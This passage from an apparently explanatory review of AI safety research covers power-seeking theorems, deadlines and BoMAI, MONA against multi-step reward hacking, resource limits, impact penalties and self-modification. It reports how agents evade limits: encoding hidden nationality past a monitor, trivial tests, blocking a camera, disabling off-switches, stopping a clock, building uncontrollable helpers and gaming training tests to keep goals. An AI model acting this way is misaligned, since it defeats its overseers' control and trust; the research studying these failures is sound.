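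He objects to counting goals because designers don't pick rewards at random. To illustrate this, he replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most goals favour going there. Then either designers could make agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all much the same, which would make counting states a poor guide to behaviour.

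Thorstad also draws on Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*. Gallow finds that if we assume little about an agent's designers, we can show only that the agent will tend to keep its options open, keep its present goals and leave less of the future to chance. Disempowering people might even reduce the agent's options, since it would have fewer agents to interact with.

Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to choose good rewards but think it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage bad forms of power-seeking. The worry is reasonable, but the theorems don't establish it. For bounded goals, the theorems are mainly useful for showing that the discount factor γ affects how widely the tendency to seek power holds, though they don't give a value of γ below which an agent is safe.

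### A deadline that moves

An agent's time limit can be a fixed deadline, such as noon tomorrow, or a sliding horizon that always lies 24 hours ahead, which a designer might prefer so that the agent never runs out of reasons to work. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) notes that a fixed lifetime is time-consistent, meaning that the agent still prefers its earlier plan when the time comes to act on it, whereas a sliding horizon of fixed length is not.

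Suppose an agent always cares about the next 120 steps and makes one clip per step. It knows that the workshop next door will become vacant at step 60, and that if it takes the workshop over, it will lose 100 steps of output and then produce ten times as much per step.

At step 0, the agent cares about nothing after step 120. The takeover would finish at step 160, so it would only lose the agent the 60 clips due between steps 60 and 120. The agent therefore plans to leave the workshop alone. But at step 60, it cares about everything up to step 180. Taking over the workshop would now yield 20 steps at ten clips each, or 200 clips, compared with 120 for leaving it alone, so the agent changes its plan and expands.

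The earlier agent can foresee this and would give up as many as 60 clips to prevent it. If it could rewrite its later self, it would replace the sliding horizon with a fixed deadline at step 120. The later self would want the sliding horizon back, so the deadline would last only if the later self couldn't remove it.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, give a general theory in which the way an agent discounts the future can change with its age, and work out which patterns of discounting lead it to change its plans. A fixed deadline keeps its plans consistent, because the agent looks ahead one step less for every step it ages and so always cares about the same steps. A constant discount factor does too, because step 160 is worth γ^100 times as much as step 60 whenever the agent compares them. Lattimore and Hutter also show that an agent that knows it is inconsistent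 still has a rational policy available. In the workshop example, that would mean planning around what its later self will actually do.

A fixed deadline is therefore the better choice for a limit that has to last, because the agent agrees with its later self about which steps matter. The agent may still have other reasons to change itself, and heavier discounting can make self-modification worse.

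### What happens at noon

An agent with a fixed deadline is indifferent to everything that happens afterwards. If the deadline is noon and the fastest way to bend the wire leaves a heater running that will set fire to the workshop at one o'clock, the fire doesn't affect the agent's score. The agent gains nothing from the fire, but it also has no reason to spend even a second preventing it.

This indifference also weakens deterrence. In Shulman's comparison, an agent holds back because it would lose something if its attempt failed, but an agent with a deadline ignores losses that come after it. If the owner of the smoke alarm won't discover the theft until the evening, no punishment can deter an agent whose deadline is noon. As noon approaches, fewer and fewer punishments could arrive in time.

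The agent does not stop at noon, either. Suppose its clock shows five past twelve, and it thinks there is a 0.1% chance that the clock is fast and noon is still ahead. If noon has passed, every action scores the same, so the agent chooses based only on the 0.1% chance and behaves as though it were still morning. A penalty for effort that also lapses at noon won't help, because the doubt reduces the expected penalty and the expected benefit by the same factor. To make the agent stop, the designers need a penalty that outlasts the deadline or a switch that someone else controls.

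The agent may also try to change the deadline. If the deadline in its goal is when the workshop clock shows twelve, the agent can get more time by stopping the clock.

### A deadline with a locked door

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), which combines a deadline with a physical barrier to address fast expansion. BoMAI works in episodes and chooses actions only to maximise reward within the current one.

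The computer is in a sealed room with a human operator. It can act only by printing text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. When the operator presses the button to open the room's only door, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step gets a reward of zero. A time limit stops any episode from lasting forever.

BoMAI can influence the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, and by then the rewards for the episode are final. Taking over a bank would come too late to increase them. In terms of the earlier calculation, the door ensures that d is greater than T for any expansion outside the room, however quickly the agent could otherwise expand. BoMAI may still seek any influence inside the room that brings reward.

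The agent has to learn all this, which makes the proof harder. BoMAI starts with a very large collection of possible models of the world, updates their probabilities as it gains experience, and plans with the most probable one. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions instead, more often when the agent expects to learn a lot from it. Cohen and colleagues assume that the agent's collections of candidates include the true model of the world and the mentor's true way of acting. They prove that, under this assumption, the mentor's involvement fades to nothing and the agent eventually gets at least as much reward as the mentor would.

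However, experience cannot always show an agent which model of its reward is correct. One possible model is that the reward is whatever the operator types. Another is that the reward is whatever a certain memory cell in the computer ends up containing, even if someone changes the cell later. The two models make identical predictions as long as nobody has tampered with the cell. An agent that believed the second might trick the operator into starting an outside process that would one day rewrite the cell.

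Cohen and colleagues therefore give a model a lower initial probability the more memory it uses to simulate events during an episode. Each extra unit of memory multiplies that probability by β, a number between 0 and 1. A model that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens needs less memory than one that simulates it. Their second assumption is that any sufficiently accurate model in which the agent's actions affect its reward through the outside world uses more memory than the true model.

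They call a model "benign" if its reward doesn't depend on outside events caused by the agent's actions in that episode. They prove that, under their assumptions, as β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that BoMAI eventually plans only with benign models and never goes back.

This is a precise exception to the idea that any capable agent will seek power over the world, but the guarantee holds only in the limit. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues have only an informal argument that the agent will learn that opening the door ends its rewards long before it knows enough to form elaborate plans for the world outside. The algorithm also can't be run, because it would have to simulate the whole world and many alternatives. Their evidence for the memory assumption is that memory use rose with the size of the environment among the better-performing agents on a public leaderboard,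 which is far from a test on models of a room and a planet.

Even with a deadline, the agent also has no reason to avoid harm that comes later. Cohen and colleagues consider whether BoMAI might threaten the operator with damage outside the room, which it would have no reason to call off. They answer that the operator could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. This works for a threat the operator recognises. But the agent might instead propose a convincing drug that causes harm ten years later. That involves no threat, and the agent has no reason to prefer a safer drug unless the operator can tell the difference.

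### Short-sighted training

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) apply short horizons to systems that people can train today. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, is for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to repeat whatever earned it reward. It addresses reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers would not want if they understood it. The paper focuses on hacks that take several steps, where an early action that looks harmless sets up a later one.

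Ordinary training reinforces an action for all the reward that follows it. MONA reinforces it only for the reward at that step, which is the same as setting the discount factor γ to 0. An agent trained this way might be useless for long tasks, so an overseer adds a reward for how helpful the step seems likely to be later, judged without seeing the outcome. The agent can then learn long plans, but only ones whose steps make sense to the overseer.

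Farquhar and colleagues prove that when an agent under MONA chooses an action, it has no incentive to control any later state or reward, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them. The MONA agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the present step.

They compared the two methods in three environments:

- **Writing tests and code.** A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. Another model graded the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that poor code could pass. Its measured reward was higher than under MONA, but it did worse on good tests that the researchers had held back.
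- **Loan applications.** The same model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that the right answer matched nationality every time and the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor hardly ever objected. When the researchers changed only the nationality, its performance fell sharply. Under MONA, the change made no difference, and the model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.
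- **Blocks and a camera.** In a simple grid world, an agent earned a point for pushing a block into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it saw a block go in. Agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera with one block and then score with both. The MONA agent pushed in one block and finished.

The first two environments had only two steps, and the third was a toy. An additional auction environment gave inconclusive results because the ordinary agents tried colluding but never settled on it. The comparison is still informative because, in the three main environments, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in how far back they passed those rewards.

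Another experiment shows how easily the protection can disappear. The researchers let a frozen copy of a model finish the loan task and used the result as the approval, instead of asking for a judgement in advance. Hidden signals of nationality returned, because the agent learned to write summaries that swayed the frozen model. The training was still short-sighted, but the approval now depended on the later outcome.

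Changing the length of the horizon doesn't reliably have the same effect, either. In the grid world, a longer horizon generally meant more hacking and better performance. But Farquhar and colleagues also construct a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead loses 91, because the path that looks better over two steps goes badly on the third. An agent may also complete the first half of a long hack for other reasons and then need only a short horizon to finish it.

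MONA doesn't prevent hacks that fit into one step. In the coding task, the model could still write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. As in the case of d = 1, a short horizon can't prevent harm that the agent can do within that horizon. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping each step safely below the size at which the agent could do serious damage, but they admit that nobody knows how small the steps would have to be for a strongly superhuman system.

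How well a MONA agent performs depends on its overseer. The MONA paper proves that the agent would match the best possible agent if the overseer's approval reflected perfect foresight, and would do at least as well as an expert if approval were based on how well that expert could continue from each step. The agent would miss brilliant moves that no overseer could appreciate in advance. The paper doesn't recommend the method for current systems, on the grounds that people can still catch and correct most reward hacking in them.

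### Goals that outlast the episode

BoMAI maximises the reward of its current episode by definition, but nobody defines a trained network's goals this way. MONA removes a reason for training to produce long plans, but the MONA paper notes that the resulting system might pursue them anyway. Carlsmith's *Two sources of beyond-episode goals* gives reasons both for and against expecting training on short episodes to produce an agent that cares only about the episode.

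Training may not produce a goal with a short time horizon, because goals don't usually come with time limits. If developers train a model to solve maths problems in five minutes, it may most naturally learn to want the problem solved, and that desire need not end after five minutes. A model that learned to want gold coins over all time might do exactly as well in training as one that wanted them only during the current episode, particularly if it didn't know that other episodes existed.

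Models may also measure time differently from people. A model might learn to finish within 100 clicks or a certain number of simulated steps, and it is unclear how that limit would carry over to the real world, where a user may wait a week between messages. Carlsmith thinks this makes goals that outlast the episode more likely, since staying within an episode means staying within a particular stretch of calendar time. If the paperclip agent measured time this way, its learned deadline would be a number of clicks or steps rather than noon.

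Or a model might start with a mix of short-term impulses, reflect on them and decide that it really wants as many coins as possible, forever. Carlsmith is wary of putting much weight on this possibility. Many reflective people still care mostly about the near future, and he suspects that researchers who care about the very long term are too quick to assume that any rational mind would too.

However, training never directly rewards concern for what happens after the episode, and penalises it when it interferes with the task. A model that spent its five minutes writing to the world to plead for a solution within the next century would score badly. Developers can also test for long-term goals by offering the model fewer coins now in exchange for more later, and train it to refuse.

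As with the tests of caution, a model that understands its situation could pass this one by declining the offer so that training doesn't change its goal. Carlsmith also considers whether training could create long-term goals because they lead to this kind of behaviour. A model might have a short-term goal that earns slightly less than full reward. If that goal came to extend beyond the episode, the model might have a reason to perform perfectly in training so that it could pursue the goal later, and training would reinforce the change.

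He isn't sure that training could find such a change, because training works by tiny adjustments, each of which has to improve the reward. No tiny adjustment to the brain of someone who wants to spend the evening with their family would make them care mainly about the distant future. But he doesn't rule it out, since networks have so many adjustable parts that intuitions about what small adjustments can do are often wrong. The best time to train a model out of caring about the future is therefore early, before it understands that it is in training.

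## Can an agent be kept to the resources it starts with?

A deadline keeps an agent from using resources that arrive too late, but not from taking those close by, such as the smoke alarm battery two minutes away. The obvious remedy is to tell the paperclip agent to use only its initial resources, R0. Whether that rule can work depends on why an agent without it would take more. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built a mathematical model of Omohundro's argument and proved when an agent in that model would take more resources.

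### A universe in regions

The model divides the universe into regions, each in some state. The agent starts with resources R0. At every step it splits its resources among the regions and chooses an action for each one. The resources it sends to a region determine which actions it can take there. Each action changes the region's state and returns resources to the agent, which may be less than, equal to or more than what it put in.

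The agent's utility is a sum over the n regions:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ),

where sᵢ is the final state of region i. The agent carries out whichever feasible plan leads to the highest total. "Resource" has a very broad meaning here and includes technology, such as a machine that turns one material into another.

The results need a few definitions:

- An agent is indifferent to a region if every state of that region has the same utility. The paperclip agent is indifferent to the corridor.
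- A null action brings in no new resources.
- A cheap lunch is a plan for one region that gives back everything it uses and at some point brings in something new. It may need resources to get started.
- A free lunch is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to get started.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares give solar panels as an example of what they mean by a cheap lunch, because panels cost energy to make and later pay it back. (Their formal definition is stricter, and requires every single step to return what it used.)

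Lemma 1 concerns a plan that takes only null actions in some region. If the region offers a "cheap lunch" that needs only resources the plan leaves idle, the agent can add the lunch to its plan. If the agent is indifferent to the region, this doesn't change its utility. Theorem 1 follows, because if the original plan was optimal, the plan with the lunch added is too. At least one optimal plan therefore takes resources from a region the agent doesn't care about. This is a weak result, since the agent could just as well choose the plan that leaves the region alone.

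Theorem 2 gives a condition that breaks the tie. Let u be the most the agent can achieve elsewhere without any resources from region i. If a cheap lunch in region i would supply what the agent needs for a plan worth more than u, then every optimal plan takes something from region i. This is because the agent is indifferent to what happens in region i, so the region is worth the same to it either way, and any plan that leaves the region alone scores less than the plan that uses it.

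The smoke alarm fits this pattern if each plan's utility is its chance of success. With R0 alone, the agent can reach at most 0.97, so u = 0.97. With the spare battery it can reach 0.99, so every optimal plan includes stealing it. Theorem 3 covers an agent that cares a little about the region. If the state of the corridor can change the agent's utility by at most 0.01, the agent still takes the battery, because it gains 0.02 at the bench. The theorem stops applying once the corridor can change its utility by 0.02 or more.

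### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy world. Each region is a row of m places, and each place holds a 0, a 1 or an X, which stands for disorder. In each region, the agent can burn one 0 or 1 per step, which permanently turns it into an X and yields a unit of energy. It can also spend a unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or back. Its utility is the number of 1s at the end, weighted by region.

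Suppose region h has a weight of zero, the other regions have positive weights and they contain at least m zeros at the start. Then every optimal plan burns all the bits in region h, or all but one. To see why, imagine that a plan has finished and left two bits in region h unburned:

- If a 0 remains in some other region, the agent could burn one of the two bits and use the energy to turn that 0 into a 1, so the plan wasn't optimal.
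- If no 0 remains elsewhere, the agent must have burned at least one bit outside region h, since region h alone could not have powered all the flips. It could have spared that bit, burned one of the two instead, and used the other to make sure the spared bit ended as a 1. Again the plan wasn't optimal.

With m = 3, suppose region h contains 010 and the only other region, the agent's own, contains 000 and has a weight of 1. If the agent is confined to its own region, it can burn one bit to flip another and finish with a single 1. If it can also use region h, it burns all three bits there to flip its own three, and finishes with three 1s.

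Giving region h a positive weight doesn't protect it either. The agent sets the region's bits to 1 or burns them, leaving at most one 0. If people live in region h and want its 0s left in place, an agent that values the region in the wrong way is about as bad for them as one that doesn't value it at all.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to argue that a powerful AI would leave Earth alone only if stripping it took more resources than it yielded. This is their answer to the suggestion that such an AI would leave people alone because there is far more energy in space. They note that an average square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day. The agent would also trade with people only while trade brought in more resources than force would.

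### What the result assumes

The theorems are easy to prove because the assumptions do most of the work:

- The agent finds the best plan there is. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that this makes it more or less omniscient, and that their model can't tell when a more limited algorithm would begin to strip regions.
- Extra resources would raise its utility. If ten clips were already certain, no plan could be worth more than u, and Theorem 2 would not apply. Bostrom's endless recounting is a reason to think there is nearly always such a plan, unless effort has a cost.
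- Regions affect each other only through the agent's resources. Taking the alarm's battery can't start a fire that spreads to the bench.
- Nothing in the utility function counts against the taking itself.
- Resources from one region open up actions in another.

Thorstad includes this model among the power-seeking theorems he criticises, and it does leave open whether real systems meet its conditions. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, formalises the same idea and concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but that the claim may have little predictive value.

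The rule "use only R0" removes the last assumption on the list. If the agent may not use the stolen battery at the bench, stealing it makes no better plan available, and Theorem 2 no longer implies that the agent will steal it. But Lemma 1 still holds. Taking the battery and leaving it on a shelf has the same utility as not taking it, so the rule gives the agent no reason to prefer either. The designers would have to forbid acquiring resources as well as using them, or attach a small utility penalty to acquiring them.

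### Whose resources are they?

The rule also needs a boundary around R0. In the model, this boundary is part of the definition, because a resource is either in the agent's set or it isn't. In a workshop, though, an agent can benefit from something in many ways without owning it.

The agent might borrow the neighbour's pliers and return them before noon. An inventory at noon would then match R0. The rule therefore has to cover what the agent uses at every moment, not just what it holds at the end.

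An agent kept to its starting resources might still trade them. If it swaps half its wire for a charged battery of equal value, the total value of its possessions stays the same, but it can do things it couldn't do before. If the rule allows any swap at market value or better, ten swaps at a 10% profit multiply the agent's holdings by about 2.6. Forbidding all exchange would prevent this, but it would also stop the agent from returning a coil of faulty wire.

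Persuasion takes even less energy. Saying one sentence to the caretaker uses almost none of the agent's charge and may get it an hour of his work. The agent may not even have to speak. If the caretaker always recharges any battery he finds on the floor, the agent can drop its battery in the corridor and wait for him to charge it from the mains.

A rule against benefiting from anything outside the agent's starting resources, R0, would be absurd, because it would forbid even the light and floor of the room the agent works in. The designers must therefore decide which outside help counts as ordinary, and an agent searching for the plan that uses the fewest resources will consider any help they allow.

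Suppose the agent's budget is one battery, which holds 100 units of charge. Working alone and slowly, it uses 90 units. It could instead use one unit to message the building's cleaning robot, which will do part of the bending using mains power.

| Plan | Charge from the agent's battery | Energy from elsewhere | Chance of ten clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work alone | 90 | 0 | 97% |
| Enlist the cleaning robot | 61 | 500 | 99% |

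Both plans stay within the budget, but the one that uses six times as much energy is recorded as using less. Tightening the budget makes this worse, because a limit of 70 units rules out working alone and the agent has to enlist the robot to finish the job.

The designers could count the robot's 500 units as resources used by the agent. But if the robot would have used 450 of them anyway to mop the corridor, the agent is responsible for only 50. The agent's total then depends on what would have happened without the agent, as do the resources used by a recount.

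Limits on each agent's permissions have the same gap. Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, found that language-model agents sharing a workspace did favours for one another that bypassed the intended review, even though each agent stayed within its own permissions.

### Low impact

Since the account depends on that comparison in any case, designers might drop the list of possessions and penalise the agent for the difference it makes. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, write the agent's utility as

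U = u − μR.

Here u measures success at the task, R measures the agent's impact and μ sets how much impact matters. They want u to have a maximum that is fairly easy to approach and R to have no maximum, so that no success at the task could outweigh an enormous impact.

To define R, they compare the world with one in which nobody managed to turn the AI on. The signal that starts the AI might pass through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it, so there is a real possibility that the signal never arrives. The AI then estimates how much its actions change the probabilities of events from what they would have been if the signal had been blocked.

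Every action changes something, if only the position of a few atoms, so the measure has to pick out changes that matter. One proposal, called "twenty billion questions", is to describe the world with a huge number of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. The measure, R, is the largest change in the probability of any combination of answers. Nobody has to measure the facts themselves. The hope is that an AI could make ten paperclips without disturbing any of them but couldn't take over the world without disturbing some. Effects that the AI couldn't have predicted don't count as impact. If it serves a voter apricots instead of biscuits and this happens to swing a close election, the probabilities it started with have hardly moved.

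Choosing μ is difficult. Designers could start with a μ so large that the AI does nothing and lower it until the AI does something useful. But Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the range between idleness and danger may be so narrow that, after a million safe reductions, the next one skips it and makes the AI dangerous. There may also be no μ at which the AI is both useful and safe. News that an AI had done something might spread and influence economic policy or later AI research, and an AI that foresaw this would have to count that influence as part of its impact.

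They therefore look for ways to allow particular large effects. In one example, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and two AIs each work out one coordinate for aiming a laser. Each cares only about the case in which the other was never turned on. In that case the laser would miss, so giving the right coordinate has a low impact. In fact both AIs are on and each gives the right coordinate, so the laser hits. This method fails if the AIs can move about and notice each other.

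The same example shows why a limit on each AI doesn't limit all of them together. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that a series of low-impact AIs could have a large combined impact. They suggest making each AI indifferent to the others' existence and outputs, but say this only patches one problem and doesn't prove there are no others.

### Compared with what?

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, separate two choices that every such penalty involves. One is the baseline, the state of the world that designers compare with the actual one. The other is how to measure the distance between the two states. Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of these choices in gridworlds, simulated grids in which an agent moves one square at a time, and traced several kinds of bad behaviour to the choice of baseline.

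If the baseline is the world's starting state, the agent has a reason to stop anything from changing. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a customer. The agent takes the dish off the belt because eating the sushi would be irreversible.

If the baseline is the world as it would be had the agent never acted, the penalty gives the agent no reason to interfere with the sushi, but the agent may undo its own good work. Suppose it earns a reward for rescuing a vase that would otherwise fall off the end of the belt and break. After the rescue, the penalty continues because the vase is intact, while in the baseline it is broken. So the agent collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. An AI would be doing the same thing if it cured a patient and then arranged for the patient to die when they would have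 died without the cure.

The stepwise baseline avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step. The agent is penalized for the rescue once, when it happens, and afterwards the intact vase is part of the new baseline. But this baseline misses delayed effects. Putting a vase on the belt breaks nothing right away, and at the step when the vase falls, it would have fallen whatever the agent did. The remedy is to simulate what follows from the action and from doing nothing, with the agent idle afterwards in both cases, and compare the results.

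Krakovna and colleagues propose measuring the distance by relative reachability. The reachability of a state is close to 1 if the agent can get there quickly and 0 if it can't get there at all. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states, compared with the baseline. A simpler measure depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline, so it gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. The relative reachability penalty is higher for a hundred vases because breaking them puts more states out of reach.

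### Attainable utility preservation

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) replaces reachable states with achievable goals. Its method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent auxiliary goals in addition to its task. The method penalizes actions that change how well the agent could achieve these goals, but the agent doesn't pursue them.

Write Qᵢ(s, a) for the total discounted reward the agent could collect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then did its best at that goal. Write ∅ for doing nothing. The agent's adjusted reward is

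R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × [Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|] / [Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)],

where R is the reward for the task, the sums run over the auxiliary goals and λ sets how heavily the penalty weighs. Dividing by the second sum keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

Give the paperclip agent two auxiliary goals, making hooks and delivering parcels, and suppose that if it does nothing, it could score 10 on each. Treat each of its plans as a single action:

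- Bending the wire slowly uses up some wire and charge, so both scores fall to 9.5. The total change is 1, and dividing by 20 gives 0.05.
- Taking the smoke-alarm battery as well would let the agent work for longer at anything, so both scores rise to 15. The total change is 10, and dividing by 20 gives 0.5.

With λ = 0.1, bending slowly is worth 0.97 − 0.005 = 0.965 and stealing the battery is worth 0.99 − 0.05 = 0.94, so the agent stays at the bench. It would steal the battery if λ were below about 0.044, and do nothing if λ were above 19.4. The safe range is wide in this example only because stealing the battery has ten times the effect on what the agent could do that bending slowly has.

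The formula penalises the theft because a second battery would be useful for other goals, which is what makes resources worth taking. It has no terms for batteries, ownership or smoke alarms. It is closely related to the measure of power in the theorems of Turner, Smith and colleagues, which averages over many goals what an agent could achieve.

Penalising an agent for becoming more capable, as well as less, helps discourage it from evading shutdown. If doing nothing would lead to the agent being switched off, then hiding from its operators increases what it could achieve compared with doing nothing, and a penalty on losses alone would not cover that increase.

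### What the tests found

Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation in five gridworlds, with 30 randomly chosen auxiliary goals. In four of them, the agent had to reach a goal without pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch or stopping a pallet on its way to someone. In the fifth, it had to rescue a vase and not put it back. An agent with no penalty failed the tests with the crate, the person and the off-switch, while the full version of the method passed all five.

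Turner and colleagues also changed one design choice at a time. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent stopped the pallet and disabled the off-switch. With a baseline in which it had never acted, it returned the vase to the belt. When it was penalized only for losses, it disabled the off-switch. Relative reachability, in its original form, failed the vase and off-switch tests, but Turner and colleagues expected it to pass every test if it used their baseline and also penalized gains. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from the baseline and the penalty on gains, and less from the quantity being compared.

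The version that passed every test planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its world. A version that had to learn by trial and error disabled the off-switch. It compared disabling the switch with doing nothing for only one step. An agent that does nothing now can still disable the switch at the next step, so the penalty for disabling it immediately was 1 unit. If the comparison had been with being shut down, the penalty would have been 250 units at the discount factor used.

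These worlds had dozens of states. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, offered a harder test based on the Game of Life, in which coloured cells live or die depending on their neighbours and a small disturbance can spread unpredictably. They thought impact measures needed more research before anyone could apply them to worlds this large and changeable.

A year later, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tried this in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020). Their agents earned rewards for building or removing certain patterns of cells but none for leaving green cells alone, and side effects were measured by the damage to green cells. A neural network generated the single auxiliary goal from random exploration, so the goal included no information that green cells mattered.

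| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns in a still world | 28% | higher |
| Remove patterns | about 75% | about the same |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns while new cells keep appearing | 39% | 11% higher |

It is surprising that one arbitrary goal did this much, but the results varied a good deal between tasks. In a further set of runs on the first task, the penalty left just over half of the side effects. Agents given a crude penalty for any change from the starting state did less damage in two of the still worlds, but they earned less reward, and they usually earned none where new cells kept appearing. Using four or eight auxiliary goals worked poorly, and the researchers couldn't explain why. When they raised λ far enough, the agent stopped moving. The researchers also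 tested the agents in the same worlds they had trained them in.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, have since applied a penalty of the same form to language-model agents. They object that the original method requires someone to compute the best achievable score on every auxiliary goal, gives no principled way to choose λ and doesn't guarantee any limit on how often the agent will do harm. Their version replaces the auxiliary goals with the opinions of weaker overseers and raises λ after each failure it observes. In their tests, the failure rate was close to their target. This is useful where failures are small and frequent, but because the method relies on failures to adjust λ, it gives little protection against a failure that nobody survives.

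These agents had little scope to look for a way around the penalty. For example, a gridworld robot that can only push crates can't enlist anyone to help it.

### Building a helper

In Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), a robot can build another robot, and it earns its reward when any robot reaches a blue button. The single auxiliary goal is to reach a red button, and the robot receives a penalty whenever its own ability to do so changes.

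With the stepwise baseline, the robot incurs no penalty when it does nothing, because the formula then compares doing nothing with itself. So the robot assembles a helper, leaving the legs until last, and programs it to wait for two turns and then do whatever serves the robot's purpose. Neither step changes how quickly the robot could walk to the red button. The robot then attaches the legs and stands still for ever, so its penalty stays at zero while the helper acts without restrictions.

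Simulating the consequences further ahead doesn't automatically close this gap. If the simulation assumes the robot will behave in a particular way, the helper can behave well while the robot acts that way and do as it likes once the robot acts differently. This workaround fails if the assumed behaviour is standing still, because the robot really does stand still. But Armstrong argues that the penalty then works like the never-acted baseline, which has problems of its own.

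A short corridor to the blue button passes close to the red one, so under the never-acted baseline, walking down it would count as increasing the robot's power to reach the red button. The robot avoids this by sending the helper. This works only if the robot can't control the helper on the way. If the helper would obey a shout of "go south!", its position would count towards the robot's own power, so the penalty rewards the robot for giving up control of the helper.

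Suppose the agent in the workshop bends spare wire into a small walking machine. If the machine obeys orders, the agent's score on delivering parcels would rise from 10 to 25, and the agent would be penalised for the difference. If the machine ignores all orders and only fetches batteries, the score stays at 10 and there is no penalty. The agent made the machine from its own wire, so an inventory of R0 shows nothing missing. Both ways of accounting therefore favour the plan that puts an uncontrollable machine in the corridor.

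Some restrictions still apply under the never-acted baseline. The helper can't use the red button to get to the blue one, because the robot would then be able to reach the red button's reward just by waiting. The restriction on having the power to do something has become a restriction on doing it. A penalty on lost power also still works. If the robot has to give the helper its own legs, it can no longer reach the red button and is penalized for that, unless the helper still takes its orders. Armstrong concludes that helpers damage attainable utility preservation more than relative reachability, which is meant to keep options open and was not designed to limit how powerful the agent could become.

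The natural fix is to count the helper's abilities as the agent's, but that requires a definition of a helper. Armstrong compares the second robot to a boulder rolling past the red button. Momentum keeps the boulder from turning towards the button, programming keeps the robot from doing so, and it is hard to see why the designers should count only one of them as a helper. A reader replying to the post considered deleting the comparison with doing nothing, since that comparison creates the loophole. But the agent would then have a reason to stop anyone nearby from getting too good at an auxiliary goal, because the formula doesn't distinguish people from helpers.

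Armstrong designed these helpers by hand for a toy world, and a trained agent might never find anything like them. With many auxiliary goals, the helper would have to leave the agent's score on every one nearly unchanged, which is much harder. But it only has to bring the penalty below the penalty for doing the job directly. The agents people would most want to restrict are also the most likely to find such a plan.

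The agent can also avoid the penalty without a helper. A robot that jammed its own steering could walk down the short corridor without a penalty, because it would never gain the ability to turn off towards the red button. The penalty depends on what the agent could do next, so an agent can reduce it by giving up options it never intended to use.

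## Would a limited agent remove its own limits or build a successor without them?

A limited agent could rewrite itself to remove its limits, or keep them and give its work to an uncontrollable helper that has none. Either way, a limit lasts only if the agent would choose to keep it and pass it on. An agent has reflective stability if it would keep its present way of choosing when given the chance to change itself or build a successor.

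There is good reason to expect stability, because an agent can judge a change only by its present goal. If the one-battery limit is part of the paperclip agent's goal, deleting it would lead the later self to steal the smoke-alarm battery, which scores 0 under the present goal instead of 0.97. So the agent keeps the limit. If the limit is only a rule on permitted actions, the agent has reason to delete it, because doing so raises expected utility from 0.97 to 0.99.

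*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains an early proof along these lines. It concerns an agent that changes itself only when the change strictly increases expected value, and it concludes that such an agent will not modify its utility function or its discounting. (The agent with a sliding horizon is different, because it disagrees with its later self about which steps matter.)

### What a perfect agent would change

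Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) strengthened this result in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and looked for cases where the argument fails. In their model, the agent chooses both an action and its next policy at every step. A policy is a complete rule for choosing actions given everything that has happened so far, and the agent can choose almost any policy. Real systems have less freedom to modify themselves, so a guarantee that holds in the model should hold for them too.

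What the agent does with this freedom depends on how it values the future:

- A "hedonistic" agent scores each future step with whatever utility function it will have by then.
- An "ignorant" agent uses its present utility function, but predicts the future as if it would go on following its present policy, whatever it has done to itself.
- A "realistic" agent uses its present utility function and correctly predicts what its changed self would do.

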